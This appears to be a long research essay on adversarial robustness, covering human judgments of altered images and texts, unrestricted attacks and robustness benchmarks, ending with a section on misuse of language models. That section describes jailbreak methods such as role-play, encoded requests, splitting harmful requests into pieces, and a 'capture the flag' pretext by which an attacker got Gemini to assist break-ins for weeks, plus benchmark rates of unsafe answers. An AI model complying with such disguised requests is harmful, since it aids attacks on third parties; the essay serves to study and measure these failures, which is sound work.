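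On average, they labelled about 64% of these correctly, much less than for the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled every other attacked picture correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

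More than a quarter of the network's supposed errors were therefore on pictures that no longer matched their official label. The exact share is uncertain because all three judges belonged to the research team. But a second line of evidence gives a similar ceiling on accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how accuracy under attack improved with the size of the network and the amount and quality of training data, and extrapolated that it would level off at about 90% however much computing power researchers used.

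This seems to conflict with Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, in which people made few mistakes about single altered pictures even at 16 levels. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, which probably explains part of the difference, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested only the pictures that had defeated a strong network. They also cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that people are easier to fool with changes designed against a network that has been through adversarial training. Such a network seems to rely more on the features that people use, so an attacker has to alter those features to fool it. As defences improve, a larger share of the attacks that still succeed may therefore change the correct answer.

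Invalid pictures don't explain most of the gap between networks and people. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison scores about 15 points below the human estimate under attack. So the assumption that small changes leave the correct answer unchanged holds for most pictures at 8/255, but it fails often enough to matter when researchers compare networks near the top of the leaderboard or treat 100% accuracy as the goal.

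### Text, where readers can see any edit

Anyone who compares two versions of a text can see an edit, unless it uses invisible or lookalike characters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an indistinguishable change has no clear equivalent in text. Many researchers kept the word "imperceptible" but changed its meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that try to keep a text looking much the same, for example by changing a few letters, from attacks that try to keep its meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still treats imperceptibility as necessary, but uses computed proxies for it because asking people is slow and expensive.

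Morris and colleagues tested whether two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve the meaning of the text they change. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer, for instance about whether a film review is positive. People rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack.

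In one case, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although many readers would say the new label was correct.

Many altered texts also read oddly. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. People shown a mixture of real sentences and ones altered by TextFooler could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

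Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They required a closer match between the swapped words and between the whole sentences, using thresholds set with human judges, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. Average ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. But the attack's success rate on five collections of texts fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

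*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks that replace words. Participants read short reviews of films and services without knowing which ones an attack had altered.

| | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the correct label | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| Participants thought a computer had altered the text | 21.43% | 60.33% |
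| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Participants correctly labelled 87.5% of the texts from one attack, about as many as for the originals, but only 55.4% of the texts from each of two others, which is little better than chance. They also saw the original and altered versions together and rated how well the altered one preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The average rating was 2.11.

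The study also found that the number of changed words, the usual measure of size for these attacks, did not predict whether the correct answer stayed the same. Texts with more changed words seemed more suspicious and less clear, but participants were no more likely to mislabel them. Changing a single word can reverse a short review, but it may be possible to replace a dozen words with good synonyms without changing its verdict. The texts were all reviews of no more than 50 words, so the result may not apply to longer documents.

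### Starting from what the attacker wants

Chen, Gao and colleagues argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022) that research on adversarial text had mixed up several purposes. Researchers use altered texts to reveal security problems, evaluate models, explain their behaviour and produce extra training data. A test of whether a model understands synonyms needs edits that closely preserve the meaning, but someone posting spam or abuse doesn't need to preserve it that closely.

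Chen and colleagues therefore want security research to drop the general requirement of imperceptibility and start from the goals of real attackers. They also want attacks tested on security tasks instead of, say, film reviews. They released Advbench, a collection of suitable datasets, and a simple attack based on hand-written rules. They report that the attack easily achieves real attackers' goals and has more practical value than earlier methods.

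Dyrmishi and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson a year later. They want human perceptibility to become "a first-class success criterion" for attacks on text. Fake news, hate speech and phishing have to work on human readers after they get past a filter, and clumsy text may not. Dyrmishi and colleagues exempt attacks on systems that neither involve nor affect people, and they ask researchers to choose criteria that suit the threat.

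The two positions are closer than they look, because keeping a harmful message intact is a different requirement from making it look natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues are right about the first requirement, since abuse that no longer reads as abusive has failed, and their figures show that many published attacks don't meet it. Whether a text must also look natural depends on what a suspicious reader would do. An insult with three odd spellings can hurt its victim just as much as one spelled correctly. Morris and colleagues expect people who download a pirated document to be as tolerant as the audience for the pirated boxing match. Phishing is different, since added spelling mistakes led most people in Yuan and colleagues' study to recognize the fake pages.

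### Who judges whether the meaning is the same

A rule based on meaning describes these attackers better than a rule based on distance, but a computer can't apply it as reliably.

A better formula for distance would not remove the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels, anyone could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. They would then have a perfect classifier and would no longer need to test the imperfect one.

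Automatic checks of meaning in text also rely on imperfect models, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* points out that an attack may succeed by fooling the check. Even a grammar checker is a poor substitute for readers. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while a standard checker found errors in only 17.7%.

Human judges disagree most about the inputs that attackers produce. In a study by Tramèr and colleagues, all forty judges gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. After the L0 attack, at least 70% of judges agreed on a new digit for 55 pictures and on the old digit for 34, but they didn't reach that level of agreement on the rest. Text is less clear-cut even before an attack. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants disagreed with the official label for about 11% of the original reviews and suspected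 that a computer had altered about a fifth of them.

Whether an edit preserves the correct answer also depends on the task. Participants in the same study gave TextFooler's altered reviews the correct label 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly less often than for the originals. Yet they rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. The reviews were still recognisably positive or negative, but no longer made quite the same points. An edit can also keep the meaning and change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" would have this effect. They also warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

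Small studies can make agreement look better than it is. *TF-Attack* (2024) reports that people correctly judged 87% of altered film reviews, compared with 93% of the originals. Ten workers rated 100 examples from each dataset, but the researchers removed data with large differences before averaging the ratings. Such disagreement may be a sign that the meaning has become unclear. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) is more informative because it also had people rate the similarity of identical texts. The researchers suspect that longer reviews made it harder to tell whether two texts were the same.

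Researchers can choose to count only the inputs on which judges agree, as the organisers of a later contest with pictures of birds and bicycles did, but they still have to decide how much agreement is enough. Bartoldson and colleagues added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and accepted a picture if two of the four labelled it correctly or if one person did with high confidence. Removing the pictures that failed this test raised their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% without any change to the network. That gain is larger than the three points by which the network beat the previous record.

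## Unrestricted adversarial examples and the case for a bounded test

The experiments on digits, photographs and reviews all started with an input from an existing collection and measured the effect of changing it. Premise 4 is that attackers also start from an input someone else has chosen. Some do, such as the pirate, who has to stream a particular boxing match, and the advertising network that has to get a particular advert past a blocker. But an attacker who can submit any input they like doesn't have to start from someone else's, and may not need to change anything.

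### Submitting ordinary inputs until one fails

Image classifiers make some mistakes on ordinary pictures. An attacker with a free choice of pictures can submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, after the set of ordinary pictures on which researchers measure accuracy. If the classifier gets a share e of ordinary pictures wrong, the attacker needs on average:

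number of tries = 1 / e

Training a classifier to resist small changes often raises e, its error rate on unaltered photographs. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the classifier with ordinary training mislabelled 10.9% of these photographs, so an attacker would need about nine tries on average. The classifier trained against L-infinity changes mislabelled 18.3%, which lowers the average to between five and six tries, and the one trained against LPIPS changes mislabelled 27.4%, which lowers it to fewer than four. An attacker who has a copy of the model, as papers on small changes usually assume, can test pictures on the copy beforehand and succeed on the first try.

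Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed made some errors on ordinary inputs, so none was safe from this attack. Many made more of these errors than an undefended model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that increases such errors should be presumed to make a system less secure unless its designers can explain why the extra errors are tolerable.

How much the attack matters depends on whether the attacker can keep trying after a failure. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social media site. Any such picture can serve as a starting point, so the troll can keep uploading. But if the site bans an account after its first rejected upload, each account gives the troll only one chance, which succeeds with probability e.

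Gilmer and colleagues give a real example involving Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The app is fairly accurate on everyday pictures, so they searched Twitter for posts in which people had fooled it. The pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These people presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, and they had no access to the model's design or training data. The example shows how little skill this kind of attack takes, but it is little evidence of how often criminals do it, because nobody had much to gain from fooling the app.

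A model with a tiny error rate may still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier work on an artificial dataset, where a model got fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million wrong, yet an attacker could reliably find errors near ordinary inputs. On that dataset, the only way to make the model much more resistant to L2 changes was to reduce its errors on ordinary inputs. Nobody had proved the same for photographs.

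Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the other four about what ordinary error means for security, and the paper presents his view separately. He argues that the number of inputs a model gets wrong is rarely what matters. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and repeatable, and whether the same input fools many models. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered picture for each original, a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, yet that picture fools most undefended models.

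Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will turn up. Suppose a share p of inputs come from attackers, and a model labels a share a of ordinary inputs and a share b of attacked inputs correctly. Its overall accuracy is then:

(1 − p) × a + p × b

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, a model with ordinary training had an accuracy of 89.1% on ordinary pictures and 0% against the five older attacks. A model trained against LPIPS changes had accuracies of 72.6% and 32.5%, so it does better overall only if attackers supply more than about 34% of the inputs. The model trained against L-infinity changes, with accuracies of 81.7% and 0.5%, does better only if they supply more than 94%. Goodfellow's example, which used a different defence and only L-infinity attacks, had a break-even point of 7.1%. The break-even point depends heavily on which attacks one expects,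 and none of these figures covers an attacker who submits ordinary pictures that the model is known to get wrong.

### Pictures with no original

An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label without doubt and the model gets wrong. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define it for pictures that look realistic enough for people to label. If Ω(x) is the label people give picture x and F(x) is the classifier's label, the only condition is:

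Ω(x) ≠ F(x)

A small-change attack also needs a starting input that the classifier labels correctly, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that has the same correct label as x. Semantic attacks remove the distance limit but still need a starting input, while Song and colleagues remove both requirements. In their example, an attacker replaces a stop sign with a specially manufactured one, which can differ in size and lettering as long as drivers still recognise it as a stop sign.

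They made such pictures with a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers z and a requested label, such as "3", into a new picture of a 3. The attack searches for a z that minimises the sum of three terms, after weighting the second and third:

1. The first is small when the target classifier confidently gives the attacker's chosen wrong label.
2. The second is small when z stays close to a randomly drawn starting list. Without it, the search might produce the same picture every time.
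3. The third is small when a separate classifier, trained alongside the generator, still recognises the picture as a 3.

The third term can't guarantee that the picture shows a 3, so five crowd workers labelled each picture and the majority decided. Workers could also answer that a picture showed nothing recognisable. On ordinary digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

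| Defended classifier | Success of small-change attacks | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with a mathematical guarantee for changes up to 0.1 | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits, Mądry and colleagues' defence | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, trained against attacks | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces (male or female), trained against attacks | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns measure slightly different things. In the middle column, the attacker had to work with each picture as given. In the last, the attacker searched for pictures that the classifier got wrong, and the figure is the share of those that people labelled as intended. An attacker who can choose the picture has that advantage in practice too, so the comparison fairly illustrates how much premise 4 restricts the attacker. The mathematical guarantee covered only small changes, so the comparison is not evidence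 against it, and Song and colleagues say they did not break it.

People could read the generated digits, but when they saw one next to an ordinary digit, they picked out the generated one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out the altered digit 88% of the time when it came from a small-change attack strong enough to fool the guaranteed classifier about as often as the generated digits did.

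An attacker without access to the target model would also have had much less success with these pictures. Song and colleagues took the ones that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network and tested them on a network with the same design but ordinary training, which labelled 95.1% of them correctly.

### A contest without a starting point

In September 2018, researchers at Google and OpenAI proposed a public contest for unrestricted attacks. Their paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), aimed for classifiers that never make a confident mistake. They give the example of a home assistant that is asked to send a private message and mishears the recipient's name. If the assistant is uncertain, it can ask, but if it is confident, it sends the message to a stranger.

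*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a challenge in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. People find this easy, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on ordinary photographs, but it is too complicated to solve without machine learning. Attackers can submit any image, and the paper suggests taking new photographs, rendering 3D models, editing pictures together or using a generative network. An image counts only if everyone on a panel of human labelers agrees that it is obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle, which rules out, for instance, a bird riding a bicycle or an aerial view of a park.

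A defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain on any image from an attacker, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. To stop defenders from entering a model that always abstained, the organisers set aside a private collection of ordinary pictures, of which the model had to label at least 80% correctly and could abstain on the rest. Defenders had to publish their code and model so that attackers could study both.

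Half of the prize money would go to attackers and half to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers offered a small reward for breaking it. Each new defence would also have to withstand every image that attackers had already submitted.

These rules allow the test set attack, since an unaltered photograph of a bird is a valid entry, but they also let the defender resist it by abstaining. A cautious model could answer only when a picture closely resembles its training data. On a social media site, this caution would send up to a fifth of ordinary uploads to human moderators, and a driverless car would need some other safe way to proceed whenever its sign detector abstained.

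The organisers began with a warm-up, in which models faced fixed attacks that a computer could grade: 1,000 images with L-infinity changes, 1,000 with rotations and shifts, and 100 with L2 changes. The contest's public page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results as percentages, each giving a model's accuracy when it may abstain on a fifth of the images.

| Entry | L-infinity changes | Rotations and shifts | L2 changes |
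|---|---|---|---|
| Google's stronger baseline, September 2018 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The contest seems never to have started. According to its page in November 2025, almost six years after Qin and Uesato's entry, the organisers were still checking that entry and "preparing to launch" the full version.

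So nobody knows whether any of these models would have lasted 90 days against people free to submit anything. Brown and colleagues had warned that many models would beat the warm-up by being tailored to its three attacks. But the warm-up needed only a computer to grade it and produced a clear ranking within months, while the full contest needed a panel of judges, a review board, an appeals process for defenders and a limit of ten images a day from each team.

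### Why researchers keep the bounded problem

The norm ball lets a computer grade a model automatically. Even critics such as Gilmer and colleagues agree that this is difficult for inputs outside it, and that clear, measurable rules help explain why so many researchers took up the problem.

A second argument is that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for security, which is how Rando and colleagues describe the norm limit. An attacker who can submit anything can also use any errors a classifier makes inside the ball, so a classifier that fails the bounded test is not secure against the unrestricted attacker. Passing the test proves little about whether it is secure against that attacker.

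This reasoning is sound only if every input in the ball keeps its correct label, and some of Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits did not. The argument is also about classifiers, and a system can be safe even if its classifier is imperfect. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and that Apple's face unlock checks a depth map and a heat map as well as the ordinary picture.

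Small changes can also be useful as a demonstration. Catherine Olsson, one of the contest's organisers, calls them "a proof of concept" in her essay *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (published as catherio, 2019). They show that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making an obvious mistake. Olsson thinks the problem is well worth studying but finds most of the usual reasons for worrying about it too literal.

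Nicholas Carlini takes a similar view in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says that a well-known demonstration that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole is not a real threat, but that it points to a fundamental weakness, because it is just as easy to make models perform badly where it matters.

Bounded tests don't always make results comparable. By 2018, three papers had together shown that the original tests of 18 defences used poor attacks and so overstated how strong the defences were. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, found in some papers, where a defence is reported to hold up better against an attacker who knows the model's parameters than against one who doesn't. An attacker who knows more can always copy one who knows less, so such a result means the tests missed attacks that would have worked.

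But critics could refute those 18 defences because the original claims were exact. One better attack is enough to disprove a claim that a model keeps 60% accuracy under any change of up to 8/255. It is much harder to refute a claim that a model is "robust to realistic attackers".

This is the main reason Rando and colleagues want more bounded problems. They accept that research on attacks can aim either to study the security of real systems or to advance scientific understanding. In security research, demonstrating an attack can be worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they think it is more productive to study formally defined sub-problems, as researchers did for images with the norm ball. They want each paper to state its purpose so that readers can judge it by that purpose.

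Their argument for sub-problems is partly pessimistic. If researchers can't solve a narrow problem with exact rules, they are unlikely to solve a broader, vaguer one. Rando and colleagues suggest narrow problems for language models, such as attacks that may only add a prefix of fixed length or edit a sentence within set bounds. Researchers have mostly avoided these and studied attackers without such limits. Some of them see that as a sign of maturity, because they think the field is finally working on real security instead of toy problems.

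Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that the focus on imperceptible changes has led researchers astray. He accepts that it produced valuable insights, but thinks it kept them fixing the same few kinds of network, which rely too much on texture and too little on shape. He would allow any change that keeps the correct label the same, including rotation, blur and shadow, and would plot a model's accuracy as each change grows from invisible to severe. He wants a harder problem in the hope that it will rule out designs that can't solve it. Borji doesn't show that some other design would do better, so it's uncertain whether the harder problem would lead to progress.

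### Whether robustness carries over

By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought solutions to Goodfellow's toy problem had not carried over to other problems. The best methods trained directly on the measure, and the resulting models seemed no safer against other kinds of change.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using a hundred classes of ImageNet photographs. They trained networks against five kinds of attack at several strengths: three defined by norms, one that changes the compressed form of the picture, and elastic warping, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. They then tested the networks with 32 combinations of attack and strength. Training against strong warping made networks more resistant to strong warping but less resistant to everything else.

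The same group's next study, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used attacks that the defender had not trained against. Six attacks made up the test: the L1 norm (which adds up the sizes of all the changes), elastic warping, changes to the compressed picture, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. The attacker chose the details of the fog or snow to cause as many errors as possible. For each attack, a model's score was:

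100 × (sum of its accuracy at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracy from training against that attack, at the same strengths)

A score of 100 therefore means that the model did as well as models trained for that very attack.

| Training | Correct, unaltered | Score against L-infinity changes | Average score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
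| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against very small L-infinity changes more than doubled the network's average score against attacks it had not been trained on, and barely reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training with a limit of 4/255 tripled the original score. Up to that limit, the L-infinity toy problem was a useful guide to the other attacks. Beyond 8/255, the L-infinity score rose while the average score against the other attacks fell, so a researcher who looked only at the L-infinity score would have chosen a worse model. Training against L2 changes gave the most protection against unfamiliar attacks, but only half as much as training against each attack directly.

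Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their figures support the milder conclusion that these defences give partial protection, which more training eventually reduces.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results look much worse, since their network trained against L-infinity changes labelled only 0.5% of pictures correctly under five kinds of attack. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Laidlaw and colleagues counted a picture as correct only if the network withstood all five attacks, whereas Kang and colleagues averaged over attacks, including weak ones. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure better fits an attacker who can try several methods and needs only one to work. A defender who expects a mixture of weak attacks might prefer the average.

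Robustness results also depend on the strength of the attack tested. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against L2 changes seemed to resist mild warping well but lost much of this protection under strong warping. A study that tested only mild warping would have reported that robustness carried over.

Tests with unseen attacks are a compromise that Gilmer and colleagues had also recommended. Researchers choose several families of changes that don't affect the correct label and keep some of them out of training. A computer can still grade the results, because each altered picture is made from one with a known label, but the defender can't succeed just by training on the changes used in the test. Kang and colleagues ask defenders not to train against their six attacks for this reason. Because those attacks are now public, the test depends on defenders complying, and real attackers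 can also invent attacks that it doesn't include.

### How far the bounded problem has come

In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the best score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is less than two points above the record Bartoldson and colleagues set in 2024, and about 15 points below their estimate of human performance. The best model also does well on unaltered pictures, so a model can have both high ordinary accuracy and partial resistance to small changes on this dataset. Even so, an attacker restricted to unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures would need only about 16 tries on average to find one the model gets wrong.

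These figures support the argument that progress on the bounded problem can be measured precisely, but weaken the argument that the problem is an easy one. Researchers can say to a fraction of a point how much better the best model is than its predecessor, and can estimate the highest achievable score. Few other questions in machine learning security have answers that precise. But steady work by many groups has not solved the problem even for thumbnails in ten classes. There is also no evidence that the last few points on the leaderboard protect anyone against attackers who ignore the limit.

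### A test problem and a description of attackers

The people in this debate often answer different questions. Goodfellow, Olsson, and Rando and colleagues defend studying the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues criticize it as a description of what criminals do, and suggest that researchers could present much of the same work as machine learning research instead of security research. Goodfellow could coauthor that paper and still add a footnote calling the study of small changes useful basic research that might one day help with security.

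A good research problem needs exact rules, reliable grading, and a solution with lessons that apply beyond the problem itself, but it doesn't need a plausible attacker. The norm ball has exact rules, and its grading is fairly reliable as long as the limit is tight, but its solutions are only moderately informative about other problems, given how protection declined in Kang and colleagues' experiments. A description of attackers must instead be accurate about what they must deliver, what they lose with each failed attempt, what they know about the system, and who might stop them.

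By that standard, the unrestricted contest was a research problem as well. It excluded any picture whose label people might dispute, because the judges needed a correct answer, but no real attacker follows such a rule. Song and colleagues likewise excluded "fooling images", patterns that people don't recognise as anything in particular but a classifier confidently labels as some object. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition has no reason to avoid such images. The contest also gave attackers the complete model, which a spammer seldom has. And it counted a defence as defeated after a single mistake, whereas a spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is still worth running.

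The questions call for different measurements. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method makes networks rely on shape can use the norm ball and the six unseen attacks without asking whether any real attacker would add adversarial snow to a picture. A company choosing a filter for uploaded pictures would do better to collect what its users and abusers upload, include plenty of unaltered pictures, and count how many attempts it takes to get a banned picture through.

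## When the attacker is the user: misuse of language models and agents

Some people ask language models to help them do harm, for example by writing a phishing email, a program that steals passwords, or fifty insulting comments about a politician. Researchers call this misuse. It can also involve language agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor.

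In research on image attacks, a small change was meant to hide the attack and keep the correct answer the same. A user who misuses a language model doesn't have to hide the prompt from anyone nearby, and for the most serious kinds of harm, there is no correct answer that a large change to the prompt could alter.

### Nobody to hide the prompt from

The person who types a harmful request also reads the answer, so there is no driver, guard or shopper who might see the prompt and become suspicious. The attacker is much like a thief alone with a stolen phone, who can hold anything up to its camera. The prompt usually has to convey what the attacker wants, but it can use any words and be any length.

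Attackers often have to hide what they make with the model. A phishing email has to convince its reader, and malware has to get past security software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt whatever was caught. The operation also copied victims' WhatsApp conversations with read receipts turned off so the victims wouldn't notice. These precautions didn't limit how the spies could word their prompts to Claude, Anthropic's model.

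An attacker who uses somebody else's device may have to hide the prompt too, as with Ling and colleagues' near-ultrasonic jailbreaks.

### Rules that depend on the input and rules that do not

Rando and colleagues explain why researchers no longer need a guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Whether an image classifier has made an error depends on what the altered picture shows, so researchers keep the picture close to the original in the hope that the correct label doesn't change.

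A rule against helping to build a certain weapon applies whatever the input is:

M(x) ∉ H for every prompt x

M(x) is the model's output, and H is the set of outputs it must never produce, such as working instructions for the weapon. Checking the rule requires only the output. The prompt has no label to preserve, so there is no need to define a starting prompt or measure distance from it. If the attacker discards one prompt and gets the instructions with a completely different one, the model has broken the rule just as badly.

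Rando and colleagues call the constraints on attacks input-dependent for images and input-independent for language. They conclude that no limit on jailbreak prompts is as meaningful as the norm ball was for images.

Attackers may even change the model itself if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its internal parameters. A person who wants weapon instructions may be willing to retrain a language model, or delete parts of it, even if it then gets worse at everything else. Researchers never allowed attackers to retrain image classifiers, because anyone who could do that could train the classifier to give wrong labels.

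The rule needs some qualification. If a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is in H, but the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues call such attacks trivial and note that there is no agreed standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

A more serious difficulty is that much misuse involves outputs that would be harmless if someone else used them. For example, a scammer could commit fraud with a translated love letter that would be innocent coming from someone in love. Whether the model should help depends on the user's purpose, which may not appear in the prompt. Limiting the size of a change doesn't help either, because changing only the name at the top of a fraudulent letter could direct it at a new victim, while an innocent letter could be completely rewritten and remain innocent.

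### Whether a rule for every input is easier to enforce

Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, that language models have made the problem easier. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, so it has to judge each picture correctly. A language model that must never explain how to make explosives can refuse to do so in every context. Its developers can also check its answer for explosives instructions without working out what the prompt was meant to do.

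The main difficulty is that the same knowledge can take many forms. A user can split a harmful request into harmless questions and put the answers together afterwards. Each answer then obeys the rule on its own:

M(x₁) ∉ H, M(x₂) ∉ H, … , M(xₖ) ∉ H

Yet the k answers together may be as useful as a forbidden one. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the model refuse some questions that chemistry students ask every day. A model could follow the rule perfectly by refusing every question, but it would then be useless.

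Defining exactly what belongs in H is also hard. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases, and later ones used another language model to judge whether it was harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. People without expert knowledge also have trouble judging answers, since they can't tell whether bomb instructions would work.

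Some researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity that precede harmful answers, so they can block those answers however the user phrases the request. Rando and colleagues are sceptical, because similar detectors for adversarial images failed against newer attacks, and researchers have already got around some of the detectors for language models. The approach seems most likely to work for narrow rules whose violations are easy to recognise in a single answer, and much less likely to work for knowledge that a user can collect in pieces.

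### From gibberish to ordinary persuasion

Some jailbreaks are unreadable. A user can run a computer search for a string of characters that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model more likely to comply. The string usually looks like gibberish. Other jailbreaks encode the request or randomly change its text. Very long prompts can also weaken a model's safeguards, even if every sentence is readable.

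Jailbreaks at the other end of the range resemble ordinary conversation. The user may ask the model to play a character, approach the subject gradually over several messages, or use the kinds of persuasion that work on people. Rando and colleagues report that attacks written by people still outperform automated ones at finding the worst failures. With image classifiers, by contrast, automated searches consistently beat people.

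Google describes a real attacker who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a computer system they had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then said they were taking part in a "capture the flag" exercise, a contest in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. This persuaded Gemini to give helpful information, and the attacker kept using the pretext for several weeks while working on phishing and break-ins.

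A genuine contestant could have sent the same message. Its wording would not seem odd to a reader, who would need to know who sent it to tell whether it was dangerous. Programmers also routinely paste in error logs and encoded data that most people can't read, and these are nearly always harmless. Whether people can read a prompt is therefore not a reliable test of whether it is dangerous.

### How much a jailbreak adds to a plain request

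In 2024 Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published AgentHarm, which tests agents on 110 openly harmful tasks that take several steps with simulated tools. Several leading models of the time carried out many of the tasks without any jailbreak. A simple jailbreak template developed for chatbots made agents more compliant and left them competent enough to finish the work. Their competence matters because a confused model could not complete a long task. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

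More recent figures come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in single exchanges, without tools. They recorded how often each model gave an unsafe answer to 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, then repeated the test with known jailbreak techniques applied to the same requests.

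The plain request resembles the starting image in an image attack, but Maple and colleagues set no limit on how much the jailbreak could differ from it, as long as it pursued the same harmful aim. They scored the answer and used the prompt only as context, much as an input-independent rule would require.

| Form of the request | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Plain | 11.1% |
| All jailbreaks, on average | 18.7% |
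| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (structured formats placed around the request) | 32.8% |
| Codes and unusual characters, direct orders to ignore the rules, perturbed wording | 12.0–14.9% |

The jailbreaks that most resembled small perturbations worked only slightly more often than plain requests, while readable role-play more than tripled the success rate. A threat model that allowed only slight edits to a request would have excluded the most effective attacks in this test. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the altered requests, so a more capable model could be more vulnerable to them.

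Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers most for the requests that models were best at refusing. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.6% with plain requests (3 of 192 answers) to 16.7% with jailbreaks. For weapons capable of mass harm, it rose from 3.7% to 17.9%. For hate, it rose only from 17.7% to 21.8%, so a user who wants hateful text has less need of a jailbreak than one who wants help with a weapon.

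The effect of jailbreaks also varied widely between models. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average in the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Those three may have detected the jailbreaks or misinterpreted them. The test included no closed commercial models, so it doesn't measure how well the strongest public systems resist jailbreaks.

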